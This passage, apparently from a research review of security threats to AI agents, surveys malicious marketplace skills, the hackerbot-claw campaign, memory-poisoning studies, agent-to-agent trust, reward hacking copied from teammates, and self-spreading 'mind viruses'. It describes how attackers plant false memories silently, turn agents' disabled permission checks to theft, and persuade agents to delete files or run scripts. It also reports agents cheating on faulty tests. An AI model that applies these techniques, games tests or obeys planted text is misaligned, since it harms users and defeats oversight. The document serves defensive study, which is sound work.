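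Koi's total had risen to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills. Estimates from other audits vary more widely. Bitdefender put the malicious share at about 17% in the first weeks, while *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, classed only 49 (about 2%) as likely malicious. None of these audits measured how many computers were infected. Antiy CERT found 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious packages that were still available, but a download does not show that anyone followed the instructions.

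ClawHub responded by scanning skills and blocking those it flagged as malicious. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven software projects, including ones belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the attacks exploited automatic checks, according to Sharma (2026) in *hackerbot-claw*. When an outsider proposes a change to a project, GitHub can run tests on it, and some projects ran the outsider's code with their own credentials. Sharma gives two counts of the projects where the attacker's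 code ran, at least four in the summary and at least six later on. The lower figure is safer because Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, treats the Microsoft case as unconfirmed.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker stole an access token, deleted years of releases and published a malicious code editor extension under the name of Trivy's maker. The extension relied on coding agents already on the developer's machine, rather than the usual credential-stealing program, to steal passwords and keys. It looked for five agents, started them with their permission checks turned off and gave them about 2,000 words of text presenting the theft as a legal investigation.

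At a project called ambient-code, the attacker targeted the AI reviewer, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The project's workflow loaded the CLAUDE.md that came with each proposed change. The attacker replaced the 109 lines of project documentation in that file with instructions to deface the README, save the change to the project and post a false approval. Claude refused and opened its review with a warning about the attack. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like ordinary review policy. Claude recognised that the file in its context was the attacker's version, refused again and recommended rejecting both proposals.

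The project's settings also offered some protection. Sharma found that they limited Claude to reading proposals and issues and posting comments, so it couldn't have changed the README even if the instructions had convinced it. It could probably still have posted the false approval, since that needed only a comment. Two refusals are too few to estimate a success rate. The first set of instructions was also much easier to recognise than the gateway request that Claude Code accepted about half the time in Forever Security's tests, because it asked Claude to announce that a prompt injection had succeeded.

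The evidence that the attacker was an AI is mixed. The profile proves little, because anyone can write one, and neither Sharma nor Cohen offers independent evidence that the account ran on Claude. Cohen found clear signs of automation. The account uploaded changes 11 seconds after copying a project, and it sent some test proposals about a minute apart. But an ordinary script with prepared changes could do the same. Other evidence suggests a person was involved. Someone started 10 of the profile's 69 automated runs by hand, in four sessions at fairly regular times of day. About half an hour after the theft of the Trivy token, the account also began updating its public profile less often, which would have made it less conspicuous. Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and strategy and used a language model to write and carry out the attacks. That fits the evidence better than full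 autonomy, though the language model's role is mostly inferred.

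## How does a false memory change the agent that stores it?

A false memory can do harm without any malicious code by changing what the agent treats as true, or as its user's wishes, in tasks that may come weeks later. Suppose the file that agent A gave agent B also contained the false claim that B's owner wants every invoice copied to an outside accountant, at an address that belongs to an attacker. B will leak invoices only if it stores the claim, any summarising preserves the meaning, a later task brings the claim back into B's context, and B acts on it.

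Researchers usually report two rates. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted content ends up in memory. The attack success rate is the share in which it changes what the agent later does. The chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Here "stored" means the content is in memory with its meaning intact. If each of the three factors is 90%, the attack works 73% of the time. If retrieval falls to 10% and the other two stay at 90%, it works only 8% of the time. On its own, a high injection success rate is therefore weak evidence of danger.

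### From a document to an action

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which content gets into long-term memory. An agent may save something because its context contains an instruction to do so. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt, such as one to save anything important. The harness may condense a long conversation and keep the summary. Some agents also turn a task they have just finished into a reusable skill. The invoice line contains no instruction to save anything, but B could still store it under a standing rule because it looks like a useful fact about the owner.

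The researchers trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and no instruction to treat outside text differently in a summary. The other five are in the harness. It mixes all sources in one context and writes to memory without a check. An attacker can trigger summarising by supplying enough text to fill the context. The harness doesn't check new skills either, and an agent that refines its skills treats every error-free run as a sign that all the steps are sound, even one an attacker planted.

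Summarising can destroy a planted memory or help it get stored. Many memory systems use a model to pick out facts from a conversation and rewrite them before storage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that this rewriting breaks attacks that depend on exact wording. The model may drop an odd phrase as noise, paraphrase it, or store it separately from the claim it was supposed to activate. A plain statement about invoices loses less when it is reworded. Repetition also helps an attacker, because a summarising model tends to treat repeated claims as important. When Dash and colleagues repeated a false claim across the material an agent read, it reached memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes.

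The agent then has to find the memory. Many systems turn each entry and each new request into embeddings and retrieve the entries closest to the request, so retrieval depends heavily on topic. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a separate model chose which memories to load. It picked the planted one 90–98% of the time when the new task was related to it, and 3–18% when it wasn't. If B had saved the invoice line in a file that its harness loads every session, B wouldn't need to search for it.

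When the planted memory was back in context for a related task, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the most effective memories resemble helpful background, such as a preference or a step in a workflow, so an agent can follow them and still do what its user asked. For example, B would send the invoice to the customer as requested, but would also send a copy to the attacker.

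### Why the agent relies on its notes and the cause is hard to find

A stored note may reach the agent without the label that marks a web page as tool output. Hermes, for example, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of a session, alongside the developers' instructions. The note may also have lost its source, as B's line about the backup did. And memory saves work only if the agent relies on it, so an agent that rechecked every note would have little reason to keep any.

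In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to a tool result and followed an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna through later sessions. Their figures allow a rough comparison between the agent's first reading of the text and its later use of the text as a memory. With an ordinary version of the text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 21–25% of the sessions in which it first read the text, depending on the memory system, and in 14–24% of cases when the text came back as a memory. Storage alone therefore did not make the agent more likely to obey it. The researchers then had a model rewrite the text to suit each memory system. The agent obeyed this version in 4–26% of first readings but in 29–64% of the later tasks where it came back. Some of that gap arises because the researchers selected the rewritten text for its effect on later tasks. Still, an attacker can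 evidently write text that an agent usually ignores on first reading but often follows when it returns as a memory.

As with the backup, the delay makes the cause hard to find. Nothing looks wrong in the session where B sends the invoice, and an investigator would have to connect that session with one from weeks earlier.

B's owner could have caught the problem when B saved the line, but probably wouldn't have. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that personal agents normally hide their tool calls and that users rarely read the memory files. Some agents also work in the background. The harness runs them on a schedule to check an inbox, and they message the user only if something needs attention.

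An agent that acts on a false memory can also create more false memories. After sending the first copy, B might note that it had sent the accountant the invoice as usual, and later treat that note as a precedent. In the tests with rewritten text, Yang and colleagues found such newer entries in 37–63% of the tasks where planted content came back. Deleting the original entry would not have removed them.

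### The early attacks

In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues (2024) planted hostile records in agents' memories and chose a trigger phrase that gives any request containing it an unusual embedding, close to those records and far from everything else. Requests with the trigger therefore retrieve the hostile records, while other requests work normally. Across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned. But the attacker needed direct write access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into someone's request.

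*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves each question with the reasoning behind its answer. When a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar records as worked examples.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient 1 to return patient 2's data. The attacker asks a normal question about patient 1 and adds the false claim that this patient's records are now under patient 2's number. The agent reasons that it should look under patient 2, answers accordingly and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the claim each time, and the agent retrieves the saved exchanges and copies their reasoning. Eventually the question looks ordinary,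 but the saved reasoning still begins with the false step. When a nurse later asks about patient 1, the agent will probably retrieve these exchanges, because the attacker's questions resemble the nurse's.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three kinds of agent running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and for 76.8% of later test questions about the same patient, drug, product or term. The rate for test questions ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this attack, unless the attacker took over another user's account.

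*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants false records of success in an agent's memory. Some agents save records of tasks that went well and imitate them later, so a record of a task that never happened can give them a bad habit. The researchers gave MetaGPT's data-analysis agent, running GPT-4o, a file that looked like project documentation. The agent ran code in the file, which built a memory of 100 sound records and 10 harmful ones labeled as validated and safe. One harmful record recommended marking a data check as passed without running it.

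Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were harmful, although harmful records made up only 9% of the memory. Well-worded records can evidently turn up in searches far out of proportion to their number. However, Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent followed the bad advice. The attack also works only on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and ordinary malware can harm such an agent too.

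### The 2026 tests

The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant. The researchers developed one reusable piece of attack text and tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's manner, and 200 were meant to change the assistant's actions, such as where it uploads files.

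When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and manner and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The harness explains part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. But Sonnet 4.6 still resisted the memories about actions under looser setups, so its training may also have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed much less persuasion, storing 62–79% of the false memories about preferences and manner when the document simply ended with a fake user review.

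In tests that ran from the original document through to a later related task, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0–73.9% of cases and its actions in 3.0–66.0%, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks, it changed conversation in at most 1% of cases and actions in at most 5%. The 60–89% in the paper's abstract covers only sessions in which the assistant had already retrieved the planted memory.

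Dash and colleagues compared two harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, in 3,240 test cases, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the model in both. Hermes stored 66.67% of the planted memories and OpenClaw stored 34.25%. The researchers call this the attack success rate, but it measures only whether a memory was stored. Of the memories each harness stored, 64.70% later affected Hermes and 17.40% later affected OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

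The harness must account for most of that gap, because the model was the same. Hermes has looser rules about what to save and loads its memory automatically, whereas Dash and colleagues say OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. False facts with no instruction attached got into Hermes's memory 64.50% of the time and into OpenClaw's 8.33% of the time. In the email, Slack and web page cases, the researchers put the hostile text straight into the context with a label, so the agent did not have to fetch it as it would in practice.

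Zhang and colleagues did far better against OpenClaw with a single email. They trained a model, MemGhost, to write emails that plant false memories. During training, MemGhost tried drafts on a simulated agent and received a reward when the agent stored the false memory without mentioning it to the user. The reward was five times as large for a memory in a file that the harness always loads as for one the agent would have to search for. In a real attack, the attacker has only one attempt and gets no feedback from the victim.

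In tests of MemGhost, an attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and behaved differently in a later session. Across 56 cases, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built on the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, the success rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple handwritten requests to silently save the memory never worked on either model.

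The test cases favoured the attacker. The researchers began with 200 cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory changed OpenClaw's behaviour when they inserted it by hand. They used 52 for training and 56 for testing. If MemGhost had failed in all 92 discarded cases, its success rate against OpenClaw over the full set would have been about 47%.

MemGhost also depends on the agent not telling the user what it did. When the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, full success on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the report would have helped only a user who read it and deleted the entry.

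Zhang and colleagues and Dash and colleagues mostly varied the attack or the agent. MemoryDojo compares five memory systems on the same tasks. Besides storage and retrieval, it measures what its designers call behavioural reach. Let z be 1 for a later task in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and 0 otherwise. Then

task-level reach = (sum of z over all later tasks) / (number of later tasks)

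trajectory-level reach = (runs in which z is 1 at least once) / (number of runs)

Suppose there are ten runs, each with ten later tasks, and the agent misbehaves in five of the 100 tasks. Task-level reach is 5% however those five tasks are spread across the runs. Trajectory-level reach is 10% if they all fall in one run and 50% if they fall in five different runs.

The table gives the results for the rewritten text. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the agent had about 50 sessions of harmless conversation in memory before the attack and then worked on a wider mix of tasks.

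| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Task-level reach | Trajectory-level reach | Trajectory-level reach with earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti (graph of related facts) | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta (layered memory, with a core that is always in context) | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0% |
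| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Graphiti stored the planted text every time but retrieved it least often. It keeps a full account of each session, but its searches return only short facts about how things are related, which can leave out the hostile part. Mem0 lost more of the planted text when storing it, probably because it keeps only the facts that a model extracts.

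### Do the attacks work on a memory already in use?

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's high success rates came from idealised conditions, because a working agent has many legitimate records that compete with the attacker's. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama. Llama had still accepted nearly all the planted records, but it followed the correct examples. When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, and the attacker planted four records instead of two, the rates rose to 38% and 27.27% respectively.

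This was a small test, with one pair of patients, one question, 50 versions of the attack text and two modest models. The original experiments used 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital's millions of records would make the attack harder still, but that depends on how many of those records resemble the question. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, where questions about different patients are short and alike. On another hospital database it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for a shopping agent it hardly changed.

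Wang and colleagues found that memory systems that extract and rewrite facts resist some attacks but not others. They gave each agent such a system and 2,000 harmless entries. On two of these systems, LangMem and Mem0, the AgentPoison attack succeeded at most 2% of the time and MINJA at most 14%. Their own attack succeeded 77–95% of the time. It uses a trigger that looks like a name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text, and it puts the trigger and the false claim in one sentence so that the system stores them together. These success rates cover only later questions that contain the trigger, so an attacker would also have to get the trigger into the conversation, perhaps through another document.

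The next table lists the results. The attack success rates are not directly comparable because each team chose its own later tasks and definition of success.

| Study | Model or agent | Attacker's access | Test setting | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Driving, question-answering and health-record agents | Direct write access, and a trigger in the later request | Under 0.1% of records poisoned | Assumed | At least 80% on average |
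| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Ordinary questions, shared memory | Memory empty or nearly empty at the start | 98.2% | 76.8% |
| Srivastava and He | GPT-4o | A file whose code the agent runs | 100 sound records and 10 harmful ones | Not measured | Not measured |
| Sunil and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary questions, shared memory | Empty memory | 100% | 62% |
| Sunil and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary questions, shared memory | Six legitimate records | 26.67% | 6.67% |
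| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models | One document | Memories about actions, related later tasks | 6.5–97.0% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B on OpenClaw | Content the agent reads | Five types of attack | 34.25% | About 5% |
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B on Hermes | Content the agent reads | Six types of attack | 66.67% | About 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw | One email | 56 cases, background runs | 96.4% | 87.5% |
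| Zhang and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 on the Claude Code SDK | One email | 56 cases, background runs | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | Conversation, and a trigger in the later question | 2,000 harmless entries | 94–98% | 91–95% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, five memory systems | One tool result | Memory empty at the start | 77.4–100% | 30.1–71.0% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, five memory systems | One tool result | About 50 earlier sessions | 47.6–100% | 0–45.2% of runs |

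The objection holds for the early attacks and partly for the later ones. MemoryDojo's test with earlier history is the closest to ordinary use, because it needs no trigger and the memory already contains months of conversation. In that test, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. In Letta it came back in 8% of tasks, compared with 56% without the earlier history, and never changed what the agent did. But even a low rate per task can matter when an agent does many tasks. With Memora, the planted text affected 5.3% of tasks but 45.2% of runs.

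An attacker can also avoid the competition by getting the false memory into a file that the harness always loads, as MemGhost learned to do. Otherwise, B's history protects it only on subjects it has dealt with before. Hundreds of past invoices sent without a copy to anyone would give B many examples that contradict the false memory, but if it had just started handling invoices, it would have none.

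## Do agents trust other agents too readily?

Many agents trust other agents too readily, but it depends on the model and on what the other agent asks for. An agent can show trust by carrying out another agent's request, believing its answer, telling it a secret, copying its behavior or adopting its instructions. Researchers have tested all of these, and the same model can be careful about some and not others.

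### The same request from a user, a document and a peer

Security researchers tested whether 17 language models would run malware that gives an attacker control of the machine. Each model powered a technical assistant that could run commands and had instructions to work securely. When a user asked directly, 7 of the 17 models (41.2%) ran the malware. When the researchers hid the request in a document that the assistant looked up, 9 models (52.9%) ran it. When one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent, 14 models (82.4%) ran it. At least six of those 14, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, had refused the request both when it came from the user and when it came from the document.

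In a later version of the work, all 18 models obeyed requests from a peer agent, a higher rate than before. The researchers had added a model and tried several wordings of the request with several forms of the command. They appear to have counted a model as vulnerable if any combination worked, because they report that a poisoned document succeeded against 83.3% of models, although the best single combination succeeded against only 77.8%. The extra attempts raised the rate for direct requests from a user even more, to 94.4%, or 17 models. The gap between peer and direct requests, which was striking in the first result, had therefore shrunk to one model. This count can't show whether models still obeyed peers more often per attempt.

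The second agent also had good reason to listen to the first. Its instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so the calling agent was in much the same position as a user. Anthropic wants a model that receives work from another model to treat that model as a user. These models' mistake was to run an obviously harmful command, whoever sent it, and the test does not show how they would treat a stranger's unrequested notes. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one version of Qwen3, obeyed the poisoned document but refused the other agent.

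### Whose answers do models believe?

Models give less weight to other agents' opinions than these results might suggest. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When told nothing about the participants, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 17.4% when the researchers described the seven as AI assistants like the model, in a study that also included humans.

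Even a meaningless group label affected how often models conformed. When a model and the seven participants were all in "Group Blue", the model adopted their answer in 16.4% of trials, compared with 4.2% when the seven were in "Group Green". But these effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. They were also much smaller than in the human experiment that inspired the study, where belonging to the same group raised conformity from 32% to 58%.

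A claim of expertise has a larger effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension questions, the models followed nine experts to a wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine language models. Friends had about the same influence as language models. When a disagreement between an expert and a language model led the tested model to change its answer, it sided with the expert in 81–95% of cases, depending on the type of question.

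The experts existed only in the prompt. An agent may therefore be more likely to get another agent to accept its file by saying that a human specialist approved it than by appealing to what two AIs have in common, and both claims are equally easy to make.

Labels can also affect how agents run a project. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied agents that coordinate other agents and can see a label identifying each one. The coordinators acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another agent contradicted it. That figure alone doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Hiding the labels was the defence that helped most consistently.

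### Setting the level of trust

Developers can tell an agent how far to trust another one. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in 1,488 conversations based on 19 invented scenarios. In each, one agent held confidential information and another needed some of it. For example, a project manager's agent might need the team's total payroll from an agent whose records also include each person's salary and home address.

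The researchers set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and measured

over-exposure rate = (conversations in which the agent revealed more than the task required) / (all conversations)

They also calculated the variance of this rate across the three trust levels, which they call authorization drift. Llama-3-8B had over-exposure rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71. Their mean is 0.327, and the average squared distance from it is 0.078, which is the model's drift. The GPT model's rates were 0.05, 0.34 and 0.41, which gives a drift of 0.024. An agent with low drift can still reveal too much. In AutoGen, a framework for running groups of agents, DeepSeek's drift was 0.007, but it revealed too much in 38% of conversations even at the lowest trust level.

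The link between trust and leaks is partly built into the experiment. The trust setting changed how strictly the agent checked requests and how much detail it volunteered, so we would expect more leaks at 0.9. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly models respond to this setting, rather than how much they trust a stranger by default. They also report that higher trust makes tasks more successful, but their success figures for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates, so the evidence for that benefit is unclear.

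The over-exposure rate was 0.41 for urgent or unexpected requests but only 0.20 when the other agent was plainly impersonating someone, so agents were more careful when a request looked like an attack. This difference is useful for judging offers of files.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

An agent can also influence others without asking them for anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

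In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission. The table gives some results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
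| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Like Luna, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated more often when the record contained one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task or the model version.

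Trust in the teammate explains only part of this. Agents were somewhat more likely to copy an accepted cheat when it was recorded as a teammate's work (all 84 did) than when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). But a chat message from the cheater recommending the approach made almost no difference; 53 of 84 agents cheated after the message and 54 of 84 cheated without it.

Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission to cheat. They often cited it in their reasoning, and changing the label alone changed how many of them cheated. Vaid also measured internal activity associated with permission to cheat in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. The activity measured 0.49 for a cheat labeled "accepted" and 0.35 for the same cheat without labels, although the margins of error overlap.

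The record also contained a teammate's cheat, which showed agents how to pass the faulty test that honest code always failed. Even when agents working alone saw only an unsigned snippet of such code, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. This may be why so many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

An agent can therefore learn bad conduct from a shared file that contains no instructions. A scanner looking for suspicious commands would miss such a file because it contains only working code.

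But the habit of cheating did not pass easily through written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All these experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often such cheating begins or spreads in ordinary work.

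### Ideas that spread through a coding team

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead an agent that adopts them to pass them on. They first tested these "mind viruses" in a team of six agents that shared a workspace and took programming jobs from a queue. One agent had secret instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages. The researchers had the language model Kimi K2.5 revise these instructions over about nine rounds and kept the versions that spread best.

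The researchers judged whether an agent was infected from the notes it chose to save. After each agent's 30 turns, they warned it that its context was about to disappear and gave it one last chance to write in its MEMORY.md file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for notes that clearly promoted the ideology, counted as an infection. The agents had instructions to record their teammates' ideas, which may have raised the scores.

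Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. Concern for whales spread within a team of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and they began writing software to translate whale calls instead of doing their assigned work. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Infected Gemini agents wrote scripts to preserve the message and often discussed converting or "purging" teammates. They rarely did anything more dangerous, and they sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only 1 of 20 trials. Viruses also spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, which then had to persuade the others.

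### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested whether a virus could keep spreading after each agent had lost its context. Every agent had its own sandbox with two files modelled on OpenClaw's, an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md that the harness copied into the agent's system prompt. The researchers connected an infected agent to a fresh one and gave each ten turns. They then wiped the context of any newly infected agents but kept their files, and paired them with new agents, so a virus could survive only if an agent had written it to a file.

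If an infected agent passes the virus on in a fraction p of its meetings, the virus tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. At p = 0.5, for example, each must meet more than two others.

Ideologies often changed as they passed from agent to agent. After several transmissions, a message about agents' dependence on American technology had become an observation about the Linux software they were running on. The infection rate did not fall as the message changed, so a virus could keep spreading after it had lost its original point. The versions that stayed intact usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

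Papadopoulos and colleagues also designed viruses that made agents carry out specific actions. The first created a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and the second secretly added a label to files that the user saved in Git. The third deleted files from the user's home folder, and the fourth ran an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread over several hops on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried to create a fifth virus that stole secrets, but it never spread on Haiku and had only some success on Gemini.

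A model's behaviour in the coding team did not predict how susceptible it was to these four viruses. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy, but it was about as susceptible to the viruses as Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant.

### Why the file matters

Most agents that adopted one of these four viruses saved it in SOUL.md, and the rest used another file. The file they chose greatly affected what happened at the next meeting. The table's last column is calculated from the others.

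| Where the infected agent kept the virus | Share of infected agents | Passed it on | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient | Success rate when the sender did its part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 71% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 55% |

The gap exists mainly because agents with the virus in a file other than SOUL.md rarely tried to spread it. The harness loads SOUL.md every session, while an agent has to open any other file itself and may then treat the contents as an old note. If the agents using other files had tried as often as those using SOUL.md, with no change in how persuasive they were, their success rate would have risen from 17% to about 42%.

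Some of the remaining gap may exist because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been less convinced by it from the start. A fair test would assign the same text to different files at random. Even so, the result supports treating a request to edit an instruction file as much more serious than a request to keep a document.

### How one agent wins over another

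The successful viruses used a handful of appeals again and again. Each of them could also accompany an ordinary offer of files or memories.

Some appealed to a shared identity. One told the recipient that it was the next instance in a line and that replacing its SOUL.md would restore its true self. Another invited it to join a chain of minds that remember one another. Appeals like these make a stranger's file look like the agent's own lost memory. But even if A and B run on the same model, they may work for rival firms, so B can't infer from their similarity whose interests the file serves. Soffer and colleagues found only a small effect from shared identity alone, which suggests that this appeal must be combined with others to have much effect.

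Another appeal was to the fear of forgetting, whether or not a model can feel fear. The cryptocurrency virus opened with the claim that the agent's conversation history was gone and only the file had survived. This was persuasive because it was true. The agent had started with an empty context and could confirm this by looking at its memory file. Losing its context gives an agent a good reason to save notes about its own work, but not to save someone else's text.

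The virus with the installation script called itself a "standard post-wipe recovery protocol". The name suggests that someone in authority has approved the procedure and that following it is routine maintenance. The file-deleting virus similarly described the computer as a shared machine that a previous user had left full of rubbish, which made deleting the files look like tidying up. B can check such a claim by looking for the procedure in its own principals' instructions or asking its user.

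Urgency makes that kind of check seem like a harmful delay. One AI supremacy virus included a warning that the user's goals would decay if the agent didn't pass the message on. Such pressure can also backfire, since several agents that refused a virus listed urgency among their reasons for suspicion.

The most interesting way one agent persuaded another was through candour. In one chain, an agent called Coral started with the cryptocurrency virus in its SOUL.md. It told a new agent, Quake, that it would be direct about something unusual in its files, and asked whether Quake wanted to see the full text. Quake replied that the exercise was more appealing because Coral had admitted it might be pointless, but that it would refuse anything deceptive or manipulative. Coral then sent the text and pointed out that it used pressuring language. Quake treated the text's openness about its own pressure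 tactics as a reason to accept it, copied the whole text into its SOUL.md and created the advertisement.

Quake had considered whether Coral was being open, but not whether its user would want an agent that advertises a coin and recruits other agents. Coral was also compromised, although as far as its messages show, it believed what it said about the text.

We don't know how much each appeal contributed, because Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test them one at a time. They rewrote some viruses to remove common themes such as persistence, protocols and mystical talk of resonance. The rewritten versions usually spread less well, especially the harmful ones, but the researchers also found effective viruses without these themes. Most of the themes were about as common in Kimi's untested drafts as in the versions that survived selection. Their frequency may therefore reflect how language models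 depict a contagious idea more than what persuades other agents.

### What made agents resist

Even when the researchers started Sonnet 4.6 with a virus in its own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Attempts to evolve a harmless virus against Sonnet also failed, because the model objected to any self-copying instructions, whatever they contained. Models can evidently learn to be wary of such messages.

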